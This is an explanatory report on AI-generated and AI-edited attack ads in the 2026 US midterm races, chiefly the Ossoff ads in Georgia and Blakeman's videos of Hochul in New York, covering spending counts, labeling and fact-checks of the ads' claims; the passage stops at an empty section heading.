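# AI-edited campaign ads in the 2026 Georgia, New York and North Carolina races

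## How AI imagery entered the 2026 campaign ads

The United States held midterm elections on November 3, 2026, halfway through President Donald Trump's second term. Voters chose the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate, 36 governors and most state legislators. During the campaign, Republican candidates and their allies ran ads that used AI to show real Democratic opponents in scenes that never happened. Democrats also made AI ads, but far fewer, and some Republicans used the technique against each other in primaries.

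Several of the targets were in Georgia, New York and North Carolina. In Georgia, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, was seeking a second six-year term. In New York, Democratic Governor Kathy Hochul was running for re-election against Bruce Blakeman, the Republican executive of Nassau County on Long Island. Blakeman's ads paired Hochul with Zohran Mamdani, the Democratic mayor of New York City, who was not on the ballot. In North Carolina, Democrat Jessica Bichler was challenging Republican state senator Michael Lee, and Jamie Ager, a farmer, was the Democratic candidate for a US House seat in the western mountains.

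Candidates' campaigns pay for some of these attack ads, and party committees or super PACs pay for others. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate its spending with a candidate.

### What the tools do

An AI-edited ad is a campaign ad in which AI tools generated or altered some of the images, video or voice. The tools are forms of generative AI. In a study of the political uses of generative AI, the Social Science Research Council defines it as machine learning that creates original text, audio, images or video in response to a user's prompts.

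The simplest use of such a tool is to animate a photograph. The program takes a still picture and a written instruction, such as "the senator laughs and looks away," and generates the frames that might have followed. The face stays recognizable because it is based on the photograph, but the laugh is made up. A program can also generate a whole scene from a few photographs of a person and a description of the setting, with invented clothes, companions and gestures. Voice-cloning programs pick up the pitch, accent and rhythm of someone's speech from a recording and can then read any script in that voice. Politicians are easy subjects because there are hours of public footage of them.

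An AI-edited ad may contain a deepfake, meaning AI-made video, images or audio that realistically show a real person doing or saying something they didn't. Many AI-edited ads contain no deepfake. In *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, Rogelberg (2026) notes that campaigns use AI for purposes ranging from replacing stock footage, such as a handshake, to creating a candidate's likeness. An ad can also mislead without misrepresenting an opponent. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* mentions criticism of an ad by Crockett, a Democrat, that used AI to make a crowd look bigger.

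### Speech, conduct and caricature

Some ads that use a real person's likeness contain fabricated speech, a deepfake in which the target appears to say words they never said. In the Texas Senate race, for example, an ad by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate, showed an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democrat, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue on God and gender. Rogelberg reports that the monologue was fabricated.

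A less clear-cut example came from the same race in March, when the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, published an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico read out posts from the social network X. PolitiFact found that the posts were real but the clips of Talarico reading them were not. This still counts as fabricated speech, because Talarico never said the words aloud. But only the performance was false, including his tone, face and apparent relish, and a viewer who concluded that Talarico had expressed those views would have been right. Fact-checkers have to assess the words and the pictures in such an ad separately.

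Invented conduct puts the target in a realistic scene that never happened, with or without speech. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, describes an ad in which an AI-made Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat running for Senate in Michigan, laughs over cards with the messages "Celebrate 9/11" and "Death to America". A group in Oklahoma spent more than $200,000 on television time for an ad that showed the Democratic nominee for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. Such pairings were common, and the Times passage in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) names Clinton and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as typical companions. A picture of two people embracing suggests that they are close without making a statement that anyone could look up and refute.

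Open caricature uses AI to show a plainly impossible or absurd scene. In Alabama's Republican primary for lieutenant governor, Wes Allen ran an ad in which a talking AI raccoon claimed to be the pet of his opponent, John Wahl. Democrats have used it too. *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) describes a largely AI-generated video in which Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey faces Trump in a boxing ring.

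An ad can be both satirical and realistic-looking. One ad against Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, depicted him in a three-way romance with Ocasio-Cortez and Representative Ilhan Omar. The premise is farcical, and the ad opened with a notice that it was satirical and made with AI. Yet the Washington Examiner reports that parts of it showed realistic-looking footage of Massie walking, dining and laughing with the two women. A viewer who saw only those parts, in a clip shared online, would have had little to indicate that the footage was fake.

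These distinctions start to matter when an ad's target objects, for instance with a cease-and-desist letter. This is a lawyer's demand that someone stop an act, sent before or instead of a lawsuit. The sponsor can then use the caricature defence, which holds that the AI scene is too exaggerated for any viewer to think it real. That seems reasonable for a boxing match with the president, but the defence covers only the scene. The raccoon in Allen's ad also accused Wahl of using a fake ID to cheat in elections, which is a factual allegation even though a raccoon makes it.

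### Counting the ads

PolitiFact judged that AI had no outsized role in spreading misinformation in the 2024 national campaign. It cites a November 2025 study in which campaigns were still wary of generative AI because they feared how the press and public would react. That changed quickly afterward, and the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks US political advertising, has the best record of the change. Political scientists Erika Franklin Fowler, Michael Franz and Travis Ridout direct the project.

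The project published its first count on May 28, 2026, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). It had found $19.7 million in spending on 33 AI-edited ads, 20 of which had first appeared since the beginning of April. By September 4, it had found at least 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending, as reported in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). On October 15, *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) reported the project's new total of $137 million. Rogelberg reports that this total covered 220 ads through October 11. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, adds that the ads ran in 34 states and that the project had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 cycle.

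On October 6 the news site Salon published *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, by the three directors, Ridout, Fowler and Franz (2026). Those numbers are so close to September's that they are almost certainly the September count, rounded. Comparing them with the 220 ads of mid-October would therefore make an increase that took more than a month look as if it took about a week.

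The reported total rose again after the election, to $187 million. Deck (2026) gives this figure in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, a short item dated November 12, and takes it from an article by Loreben Tuquero at Poynter, a journalism institute. Deck does not say who calculated it, but puts it at more than 3,000 times the 2024 level. That is consistent with the Wesleyan baseline of under $50,000, so the figure probably continues the Wesleyan series.

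| Published (2026) | AI-edited ads | Spending | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending | Ads with no AI label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | not given | 52% |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 83% | 69% |
| October 15 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 88% | 73% |
| November 12 | not given | $187 million | 90% (see below) | not given | not given |

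The project's staff find the ads by searching for AI disclaimers, following news reports, and using information from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising. Student coders who watch ads for the project also flag likely AI visuals, which the team then confirms. This flagging had only just begun in May, so some of the growth between May and September must come from a more thorough search, although that could hardly account for a fivefold rise on its own.

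The dollar figures are AdImpact's estimates of what sponsors spent to place each ad on broadcast television, on connected television (streaming through a TV set) and online. They exclude the cost of making the ads but include the full cost of placing an ad, even if the AI material lasts two seconds. A video that a candidate posts for free on a personal account adds nothing to the total, however many people watch it.

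All the totals are minimums, as the project stresses. Franz said in May that its staff could catch obvious deepfakes, such as an ad in the Maine governor's race that showed Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate on the back, but missed subtler uses of AI. No federal rule requires a label, so an AI-made street scene or handshake can easily pass for ordinary footage.

Even so, AI-edited ads were a small part of the campaign. Total political ad spending had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), and $137 million is about 2 percent of that. The Ohio Senate race alone drew just over $100 million in the two weeks to October 11.

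Republicans sponsored more of the ads than Democrats in every count, and independents and issue groups sponsored the rest. The Democratic share was 18 percent in May, 11 percent in September and 12 percent in October. Ridout attributes the gap to Republican voters being more relaxed about the technology and to Democrats running a greater reputational risk when they use a tool they say the government should regulate. Talarico ran an ad titled "Made by humans, not AI."

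Deck gives the 90 percent reported in November as the Republican share of ads, but it seems more likely to be the share of spending, which was 88 percent in October. If 81 percent of 220 ads were Republican in mid-October, the share of ads could reach 90 percent only if sponsors added nearly 200 more in the last three weeks, all of them Republican. The item does not settle which measure is correct.

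### Ads without a label

In October, Rogelberg reported in Fortune that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos did not disclose the use of AI, a figure he took from the Wesleyan Media Project's October 15 release. According to Greenwood, 27 percent of the 220 ads behind that figure had a disclosure label telling viewers that the ad's makers used AI. The other 73 percent, about 160 ads, had none.

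The 220 ads are only the ones the project found, and labeled ads are easier to find because one of its methods is searching for labels. Fowler told reporters that without a disclaimer, it would be hard to know that some ads used AI. Thirty states require some kind of label, and Raw Story reports that many of the ads could be identified only because they aired in one of those states. The AI-edited ads the project missed are therefore probably mostly unlabeled, so the true share without a label is likely higher than 73 percent.

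The unlabeled share rose from 52 percent in May to 69 percent in September and 73 percent in October, but a good part of the rise may come from the same bias rather than from growing secrecy. In May the project was relying mostly on disclaimers and press reports, and its coders had barely started to look for unlabeled AI visuals. In the September release, unlabeled ads accounted for 78 percent of the spending, so on average they had somewhat more money behind them than labeled ads.

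The 73 percent figure covers both ads that showed AI-generated versions of real politicians, which made up about half of the ads or slightly fewer, and ads where AI supplied only a background. It is therefore not the rate for deepfakes of opponents. It also doesn't measure lawbreaking, because 20 states had no labeling rule.

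## Jon Ossoff and the cosmetics ads in Georgia

Republicans began using AI against Jon Ossoff a year before the election, when they had not yet chosen his opponent. The first video made him appear to say things he had not said. The best-known ads, from September 2026, show him in a beauty salon.

### The Collins video

On November 10, 2025, the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman from Georgia, released a video in which Ossoff appears to address voters. Collins was competing for the Republican nomination with Buddy Carter, another congressman, and Derek Dooley, a former football coach. The federal government had been shut down since October 1, and Ossoff had just voted against ending the shutdown.

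The figure in the video introduces himself as Ossoff and announces that he has "just voted to keep the government shut down". People tell him this will hurt farmers, he adds, but he wouldn't know, because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram." He doubts that anyone on SNAP, the federal food aid program, comes to his fundraisers in New York or California, "so who cares?"

According to Patricia Murphy's column *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025), Mike Collins's campaign staff took Ossoff's official Senate portrait, in which he wears his Senate pin, and added a script they had written, spoken in an AI-generated copy of his voice. *Rep. Collins unveils AI ad criticizing Sen. Ossoff over government shutdown*, a local news report, quotes a post on X in which the campaign wrote that Ossoff could never say no to "his boss", the Senate Democratic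 leader Chuck Schumer. In *Georgia Rep. Mike Collins' campaign uses AI-generated deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff*, CBS News described the video as depicting Ossoff mocking farmers and defending a shutdown.

The ad goes further than the Texas one in which James Talarico seemed to read out his own posts, because Collins's campaign also made up the words Ossoff appears to say. Ossoff's vote was real, but Collins's scriptwriters wrote the sneer at farmers and people on food aid. The Georgia Democratic Party replied that Collins should instead explain his support for "doubling Georgians' health insurance premiums," a reference to the insurance subsidies that most Senate Democrats wanted to extend before they would vote to end the shutdown.

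The video had a small disclosure label, but viewers on a phone could see it only after opening the video in full screen and tapping again to clear the caption that covered it. Murphy heard about the video from a friend who called, incredulous that Ossoff would say such things. Murphy thought the lines were over the top, but still wrote that it was "not entirely clear" whether the video was authentic. Nathan Price, a political scientist at the University of North Georgia, told the Atlanta station WSB-TV that "some people are going to believe what they see." Murphy's account is consistent with that, though it is only one anecdote.

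All this would have made the caricature defence awkward, and the Collins campaign didn't rely on it. A spokesman told Murphy that the campaign would be "at the forefront" of tactics that "pierce through lopsided legacy media coverage". Later that week, in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Ossoff pledges not to use deepfake campaign videos, while Collins digs in* (2025), the campaign added that it was pleased that people were talking about the shutdown and would keep using "all methods permissible under the law". WSB-TV reported that the video was legal. Collins had endorsements from two Republican state representatives whose bills against deceptive campaign deepfakes had twice passed the Georgia House and died in the state Senate.

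At a Senate Rules Committee hearing in 2023, Ossoff had warned that anyone could use AI to depict a senator or a candidate "making statements we never made". After the Collins video, the Journal-Constitution asked the leading Senate campaigns to promise not to use deepfakes that fabricate an opponent's words or actions to mislead voters. Only Ossoff's campaign agreed without qualification. An aide said that candidates would need such a video only if "they didn't think they could win on their own". Carter's campaign did not respond. Dooley's mocked Collins for "shooting himself in the foot" but did not make the promise.

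### AI ads from the national party

The National Republican Senatorial Committee released its own AI-edited ad against Ossoff in December 2025, timed to the University of Georgia's appearance in a conference championship football game. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AI is coming for your kids and votes. Georgia should act now* (2025) describes two lifelike AI-generated sportscasters in front of an immigration detention center. They introduce "the illegals on Team Ossoff", followed by AI-generated videos of immigrants recently charged with or convicted of violent crimes. The article calls it wrong to say that Ossoff wanted these people on his "team". The ad had a small disclaimer at the bottom of the screen.

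In the spring of 2026, a committee ad connected Ossoff to the murder of Laken Riley, a nursing student killed in Athens, Georgia, in 2024 by a Venezuelan man who was in the country illegally. A committee spokesman called the murder "the direct result" of "open-border policies" that he attributed to Ossoff and Kamala Harris. According to the Washington Examiner's *Jon Ossoff hit on border security in new ad*, this ad also contained AI-generated clips, and Ossoff's campaign did not respond to a request for comment. The main accusation in both ads was a political one about immigration, and the committee could have made it with stock footage.

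### The forklift ad and its sequels

The makeup ads were different because they depended on AI for their pictures. The Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC supporting Senate Republicans, released the first of them on September 4, 2026, after Collins had become the Republican nominee. Its allied nonprofit, One Nation, had started a $5 million ad campaign against Ossoff in July 2025. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) linked One Nation to John Thune, the Senate majority leader. The newsletter Popular Information points out that One Nation does not have to disclose its donors. Super PACs do, but their donors can include nonprofits that keep their own donors secret.

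Torpy (2026), in *Ossoff makeup ads hint of Collins’ flagging foundation*, a column for the Journal-Constitution, describes the ad's "meaty-faced actor", who sits on a forklift and winces at the thought of Ossoff wearing makeup. The actor says Ossoff "spends more money than any other Washington politician on hair and makeup", and "even more than the ladies". He calls the senator a "pretty boy" and a "phony" who should "put down the mascara". Buis (2026), in *Ossoff Holds Virtual Conference as New Makeup Ad Drops*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal, also quotes the ad's claim that Ossoff "voted to raise taxes by two grand, and to tax overtime too".

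In between, the ad shows AI-generated deepfakes of Ossoff getting a manicure, a facial and a blow-dry at the salon. The fund had some factual basis, because Ossoff's campaign had paid a makeup artist. But those payments were for makeup, and none of the reported spending was for the salon services shown.

These pictures would be harder to defend as caricature than a talking raccoon. Plenty of men have manicures, and a viewer who looked up halfway through could take the images for real photographs. But viewers can tell from the actor's joking tone that the fund is making fun of Ossoff and not presenting evidence. Fooling a viewer would also do fairly limited damage, since the belief that Ossoff goes to a salon is less harmful to him than the belief that he despises people on food aid.

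The fund posted the ad on several social media platforms and ran it on television. Torpy writes that the goal was to air it during college football games, so for the second time in a year Republicans were aiming an AI-edited ad about Ossoff at football fans.

In *He Feels Pretty! Jon Ossoff Wanted Ad About His 'Makeup Budget' GONE*, posted on the conservative site Twitchy on September 15, Sam J. (2026) welcomed a new ad that mocked Ossoff's vanity. By October 19 there was a series of ads. In *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, an Axios survey of AI attack ads around the country, Solender (2026) reports that the fund's ads showed Ossoff getting beauty treatments and said that he "talks pretty" but has "an ugly record" and "a lot to cover up". Those puns don't appear in the parts of the forklift script that Torpy and Buis quote, so they probably come from the later ads.

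Solender reports that the fund's ads did not disclose the use of AI, which Georgia law did not require. A super PAC could label this sort of attack, as the Michigan ad against Abdul El-Sayed did with both a written and a spoken notice. Two earlier AI-edited attacks in Georgia also reportedly carried small labels.

### The makeup-spending claim

The claim about Ossoff's spending goes back to a July 23, 2026 article in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site. For *Jon Ossoff Spends Thousands on ‘Makeup Services’*, Ross (2026) reviewed federal disclosures, in which campaigns must report their larger payments and briefly describe their purpose. Ross found that since February Ossoff's campaign had paid $2,887 to Stephanie Ponder, an Atlanta makeup artist whose film credits include *The Notebook*. The latest payment was $900 on June 10. The article compares this spending with figures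 for two Democratic congresswomen, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York and Rashida Tlaib of Michigan.

| Candidate | Reported spending in 2026, as of July | Description in the disclosures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jon Ossoff | $2,887 | "makeup services" |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | $1,837.93 | "campaign event hair & makeup services" |
| Rashida Tlaib | $320 | "hair and makeup services" |

Ross concluded that Ossoff had reported spending more on makeup than any other federal candidate that year. The claim in the forklift ad is much broader. It has no time limit, compares Ossoff with every "Washington politician" instead of with the candidates who file these reports, and includes hair, although Ossoff's payments were for makeup alone.

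Campaign disclosures could hardly prove the broader version, because they show only what a campaign paid for and how it described the payment. They don't include makeup that a politician buys privately or gets free at a television studio. A campaign that hires a film crew for a flat fee might report the makeup as video production. Spending on makeup for officials who aren't running for office wouldn't appear in campaign reports either. Torpy's column, as recounted in Raw Story's *MAGA Senate hopeful’s ‘desperate’ makeup stunt torched amid blistering ad war* (2026), mentions one such official, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had a room at the Pentagon converted into a makeup studio for television appearances, according to department officials.

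The ad's claim is unproven. Ossoff may well have been the top reported spender on makeup among federal candidates in the first half of 2026, but the evidence even for that comes from the Free Beacon's search, since Torpy and Buis both take the $2,887 figure from its article.

The claim also involves very little money. Ossoff ranked first in Ross's comparison by about $1,050, ahead of a second-place total of $1,838. Buis reports that Ossoff had raised more than $98 million since 2021, so the payments to Ponder come to about three cents for every $1,000 raised.

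The tax lines in the ad got much less attention, though they would matter more to most voters if they were true. They almost certainly refer to Ossoff's 2025 vote against the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending law, which extended expiring tax cuts and created a temporary deduction for overtime pay. The first line has some basis, because many people's taxes would have gone up if Congress had let the old cuts expire. The second is weaker, because overtime pay was already taxable and Ossoff voted against a bill that, among many other things, would reduce the tax on it. Popular Information found a similar problem in a One Nation ad, which said that Ossoff had voted for higher taxes on Social Security recipients earning under $75,000. The law left the taxation of Social Security income unchanged and created an extra $6,000 deduction for seniors, whether or not they collected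 Social Security.

### The attack on Ossoff's masculinity

Torpy thought Republicans used the forklift ad to make voters see Ossoff as "kind of a girly man". Much in the ad supports this. "Even more than the ladies" is an insult only if a man ought to spend less than women do, and a burly worker on a forklift delivers the line. Torpy thought the football slots had the same purpose, because "the pigskin crowd doesn't go for that kind of thing".

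The ad can also be read as an attack on Ossoff for being fake. Ross spends several paragraphs on how journalists had written about Ossoff's looks and polished videos. Vogue had compared him to "an attractive camp counselor", the television host Chris Hayes had said that he "could be in a movie", and a profile in Puck had suggested that he was remaking himself for a presidential run in 2028. On this reading, makeup stands for a manufactured image, and the key words are "phony" and "a lot to cover up". Both readings probably fit the script, but the AI pictures fit Torpy's better, because a manicure doesn't affect how a senator comes across on camera.

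Torpy also argued that the ad made an issue of something ordinary. Tymeka McNeal Juniors, a makeup artist who worked for CNN for 14 years, told him that makeup on television is "a technical necessity". Republicans use it too. Besides Hegseth, Torpy mentioned Trump, who reportedly keeps Swiss-made face makeup close by. He asked Collins's campaign what foundation the congressman used, if any, and got no answer. Ossoff's campaign told him the senator was facing a desperate opponent.

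Torpy agreed and compared the ad to a wild punch from "a flailing candidate". That goes a little too far, since the ad came from the Senate Leadership Fund, not Collins's campaign. The ad is better evidence of what the fund's strategists thought would work than of how his campaign was doing.

The fund responded to its critics by making more of the ads. Conservative writers defended them mostly by mocking Ossoff for objecting. Sam J. called his complaint a tantrum that had backfired, and Arama (2026), in *Hilarious*, wrote on the site RedState that he had "flipped out". Their argument, which is similar to the caricature defence, is that the ad is a joke, so anyone who objects has no sense of humor. It doesn't address whether the pictures could mislead someone, or the factual claims about spending and taxes that came with the joke.

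### The demand to take the ad down

Ossoff was asked about the forklift ad's use of AI on the day it came out, during a virtual news conference carried by C-SPAN. In the clip transcribed in Grabien's *Sen. Ossoff on AI-Generated Deepfake of Him in Campaign Ad*, he called deepfake videos in political advertising "deeply troubling" and a "slippery slope" toward "the destruction of truth in political debate". For that reason, he said, the ad "should come down immediately". He also called on Collins to condemn it and pointed out that Collins had himself used deepfakes to deceive voters.

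Ossoff objected to the method. In these remarks he didn't dispute the makeup payments or say that the ad broke any law. The slippery slope is a natural argument for someone in his position, because it concerns where such ads might lead and doesn't depend on this one doing much harm. But it gives a television station little reason to drop this particular ad. The Collins video was the stronger example of what he was warning about, since it attributed contemptuous statements to him in his own voice.

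Buis countered that Ossoff's campaign had misled voters too, without AI. In a 2025 radio interview, Collins had promoted Trump's tax cuts as a way to help people "get off of Medicaid, get off of Social Security" and return to work. Ossoff's ads turned this into the claim that Collins "wants to push you off Social Security". PolitiFact also rated the claim in a June 2026 Ossoff ad Mostly False because it left out critical facts (Brasch, 2026, *Did Mike Collins 'admit' that Trump was in the Epstein files?*). It rated Collins's statement that Ossoff had voted against the Laken Riley Act False.

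These examples are a fair reply to any suggestion that deception in the race began with AI, but a weaker reply to Ossoff's complaint about deepfakes. Collins really gave the radio interview, so a doubtful voter or reporter can find it and hear the rest of the sentence, whereas there is no fuller recording of the manicure to check.

The demand did not stop the ads. The follow-up appeared about a week and a half later, and in mid-October Solender described a series of them. Neither Solender nor Buis mentions a cease-and-desist letter or a station that dropped the ad, so Ossoff seems to have made his case to the public rather than through lawyers. Stations could have refused the ad, since federal rules let them reject ads from super PACs.

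In 2020, the campaign of David Perdue, the Republican senator whom Ossoff went on to defeat, ran a fundraising ad with an altered picture of Ossoff, who is Jewish, in which his nose was larger. Perdue's campaign deleted the ad after it was criticized. Good Morning America reported that Ossoff then asked Perdue to donate the money the ad had raised to groups that promote tolerance. Perdue had to answer for the picture under his own name, and an accusation of antisemitism is far more damaging than one of bad taste. The Senate Leadership Fund, by contrast, wasn't on the ballot, and the complaint gave it a subject for another ad.

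Politicians in other states had more success against AI-generated ads in 2026. In Tennessee, a Virginia-based group spent nearly $500,000 to broadcast an ad in the Nashville area with an AI-generated likeness of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican running for governor, and a jingle about drug makers paying her to pass their bill. Her lawyer sent the group a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of defamation. Axios' *Sen. Blackburn fights AI-generated attack ad* (2026) reports that, according to her campaign, the cable company Comcast and the ad firm Viamedia took the ad off the air. Tennessee law requires disclosure when an ad uses a deepfake of a candidate, and the ad all but accused Blackburn of taking a bribe. Ossoff had no such law to cite, and he would have a harder time arguing that an ad about a facial was defamatory.

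In Mississippi, Scott Colom, the Democratic candidate for Senate, also targeted a Republican. He posted a 19-second AI video of a woman resembling Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith hurrying away from reporters, with the caption "Based on a true story" and no AI label. On October 23, the state's Republican attorney general said the video appeared to violate Mississippi's deepfake law and warned Colom that she might go to court. He agreed the same day to delete it. Arrington (2026), in *AG warns Colom to pull A.I. ads or face injunction*, compares the dispute to the one over the Ossoff ads and notes that the Mississippi law exempts satire and parody without defining them. Colom called the video "clearly" parody, though a week earlier he had said, "I'm portraying a true story."

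## Bruce Blakeman's ads pairing Kathy Hochul with Zohran Mamdani

In New York, Republican Bruce Blakeman also called his AI-edited ads satire, and he had far more of them. Newsday's *Blakeman is releasing generative AI campaign videos* (2026) counted at least 17 videos with apparent AI content that he posted between January 1 and July 17. Many of them mocked Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani together. Blakeman's campaign posted the videos under his name, so he had to answer for them himself, as Mike Collins did in Georgia.

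New York, unlike Georgia, required a label on "materially deceptive" AI media in campaigns, with an exception for satire and parody. Whether the videos needed labels therefore depended partly on whether they counted as satire or parody. In August, the chair of the state Democratic Party filed a complaint about missing labels.

### The cartoon and the basketball game

One of the first videos to cause trouble was a May cartoon in the style of *South Park*. City & State's *Hochul said what???* (2026) describes Hochul and Mamdani facing an angry town hall about green energy rules. The cartoon Mamdani calls higher utility costs "a good thing because they encourage behavior change", and the cartoon Hochul admits that the transition "may cause temporary hardship". The voices were AI copies of the two politicians' real voices, but neither had said these things.

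Nobody would take the drawings for real, but Sarah Steiner, an election lawyer, told City & State that an average viewer could reasonably think the campaign had put genuine audio into a cartoon. The script makes that mistake more likely, because some supporters of green energy do argue that higher prices change behavior. The caricature defense covers only the pictures, not the fabricated speech.

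The video had no disclosure label when Blakeman posted it. After City & State asked about this, his campaign added a "Made with AI" tag to the post on X but left the video unchanged. Madison Spanodemos, a campaign spokeswoman, said that satire needed no disclaimer and that the campaign had added one anyway because it had "absolutely nothing to hide".

Blakeman's next ads had a basketball theme, after the New York Knicks reached the NBA Finals. *Blakeman and Trump's anti-Hochul AI images are no slam dunk* (Campbell, 2026) describes a video in which a very muscular Blakeman in a Knicks jersey steals the ball from Hochul and Mamdani, leaps over Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, and dunks. He seems to score in the basket that the two Democrats were attacking, and the crowd chants a garbled version of his name. This video had a small "AI" in the top right corner. Another, dated June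 13, showed Blakeman and Hochul as players at a Knicks game and had no AI disclosure, according to Newsday.

President Trump and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas posted similar AI images of themselves dunking on Hochul. At that stage she responded with a joke, telling reporters she was surprised to learn that the two men, who oppose letting transgender women play in women's sports, supported "men and women competing in the same sport together".

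### The AI Hochul's confession

On July 7, Blakeman posted a minute-long ad in which a realistic AI-generated Hochul talks to the camera throughout. The most detailed account is *Bruce Blakeman Releases AI Kathy Hochul Campaign Ad* (2026), by the staff of conservative broadcaster Sean Hannity's website. It calls the ad a satirical "confession" and says it makes no attempt to hide what it is. Mamdani doesn't appear in any of the scenes the article describes.

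| Scene | Policy claim | What the scriptwriters invented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hotel lobby full of immigrants waiting to check in | The state gave illegal migrants "luxury accommodations" | Hochul showing off the hotel |
| City park lined with homeless people | Taxes rose by $8 billion to pay for things like sex workers' health care and no-bid contracts | Hochul calling these "the programs that matter" as she walks past |
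| Wind turbines, then a reception for donors | Energy contracts with foreign companies pushed up bills | Hochul's pleasure at being on the guest list for "the best donor dinners" |
| No setting given | Tolls and fares went up more than 20 times | Her motive, which is to make driving and the subway too expensive for "regular people" |
| Outside a police precinct | The end of cash bail helps violent criminals | Hochul introducing a tattooed "nice young man", who offers crack |
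| City street | Blakeman would cut taxes and make the state safe | Hochul asking voters to keep New York "unsafe and unaffordable" |

The ad closes on a mock campaign sign from "Criminals, Cronies, and Illegal Immigrants for Hochul".

In most of these scenes, the AI Hochul admits to a bad motive as well as a bad policy. Fares and tolls did go up, for example, but the scriptwriters invented her wish to keep ordinary people off the subway. If an announcer had made the same accusation, viewers would have recognized it as the opponent's opinion, but these scenes present it as an admission in Hochul's own face and voice.

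In the post accompanying the video, Blakeman repeated three of the claims as his own. He blamed Hochul for $8 billion in higher taxes, for tolls and fares rising "21x", and for putting violent criminals back on the street by ending cash bail. He did not repeat the AI Hochul's lines about hotels, sex workers and donor dinners.

The bail claim is mostly wrong. In 2019, two years before Hochul became governor, Governor Andrew Cuomo signed the law that ended cash bail for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies. Judges can still set bail for most violent felonies, and Hochul later signed changes that gave them more discretion. The toll claim depends on what "21x" means. It presumably means 21 separate increases, but it can also be read as a 21-fold increase, and the basic subway fare has risen only from $2.75 to $3 under Hochul. The tax figure is hard to assess because the post doesn't give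 a period or list the taxes.

Some of the other lines have a factual basis. New York City housed many migrants in hotels, partly with state money, and the state has awarded offshore wind contracts to European companies. These facts don't establish that the hotels were luxurious or that the contracts are why bills went up.

As a whole, the speech is too absurd to pass for a real one, since no governor would ask voters to keep her state unsafe. This makes it easier to defend than the Collins video, in which the fake Jon Ossoff talked much more like a real senator. But most of the absurdity is in the crack dealer and the closing appeal. If someone clipped the hotel line and shared it alone, it would look like a governor boasting about a policy that her critics really do accuse her of.

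### Bank robbery, poker and "delusion pills"

Other videos made no detailed argument. Cruz (2026), in *Bruce Blakeman has defiant message for Dems angry about his AI ads*, a New York Post story from August 12, describes one in which Hochul appears to rob a bank and another in which she and Mamdani play poker with taxpayers' money. Newsday's July article also mentions portrayals of the pair as thieves and as professional movers. The movers are presumably a joke about people leaving the state. It isn't clear whether the likenesses speak in these videos.

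The robbery and the poker game are metaphors for high taxes and careless spending. They contain no figure or date that a fact-checker could look up, and hardly anyone would believe that the governor had held up a bank. They come closer than the other videos to traditional editorial cartoons, although those cartoons don't use lifelike images of politicians.

Drug dealers appear in at least two of the ads. One is the man outside the precinct in the July 7 ad. In a separate ad, also from before July 22, made-up supporters endorse Hochul, including a dealer, an undocumented immigrant and the chief executive of an energy company. This ad is probably the source of "White Boy Rej," a dealer Cruz mentions alongside endorsements from migrants and lobbyists. The ad does not fabricate statements by Hochul herself.

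On September 1, Blakeman posted a 43-second spoof of a prescription drug commercial. *The Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video* (Cole, 2026), an article on the technology site 404 Media, describes scenes of Hochul and Mamdani gardening, riding bicycles and "vaguely colluding" to make the state unaffordable. In the post, Blakeman accused them of treating the cost of living with "delusion pills" and listed the side effects of their policies, including 48 utility rate increases. He promised to abolish state income tax on the first $50,000 a person earns and to cut utility bills in half. Cole doesn't report whether the video had a label.

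Not all of Blakeman's digital ads depended on invented scenes. According to *Blakeman launches digital ad targeting Hochul over remarks* (2026), a staff report on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, he began a digital ad campaign on August 26 about Hochul's comments on Black children and computer skills. His campaign said the comments relied on racial stereotypes. Viewers could look up what Hochul had said and judge that claim for themselves.

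In September the comedian Justin Tyler found himself in a Blakeman ad on Instagram, saying "Worst governor ever." Hell Gate's *Bruce Blakeman Is the Governor of Slop* (2026) reports that the campaign took the clip from a sketch Tyler made about 15 years earlier. Tyler had never met Blakeman and was not a fan of his. The clip seems to be unaltered, so the campaign may not have needed AI to make him look like a supporter.

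Blakeman's AI videos were still part of the race in late October. In *Bruce Blakeman and Kathy Hochul social media strategies diverge*, a review of the candidates' social media published on October 22, Clukey (2026) named AI-generated content and influencer networks as the main features of Blakeman's approach. Hochul relied more on videos about her record and on testimonials from her family and other politicians.

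Hughes (2026) reports in *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads* that many of the videos had a disclosure at the end, but others had none. Kovac (2026) reports in *State Democratic chair files complaint against Blakeman over AI campaign ads* that the campaign posted a video without a disclaimer on August 10, the day of the complaint. The campaign didn't answer Newsday's questions about its policy. A label at the end is of limited use on social media, where people often scroll on before a video finishes.

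### The real alliance

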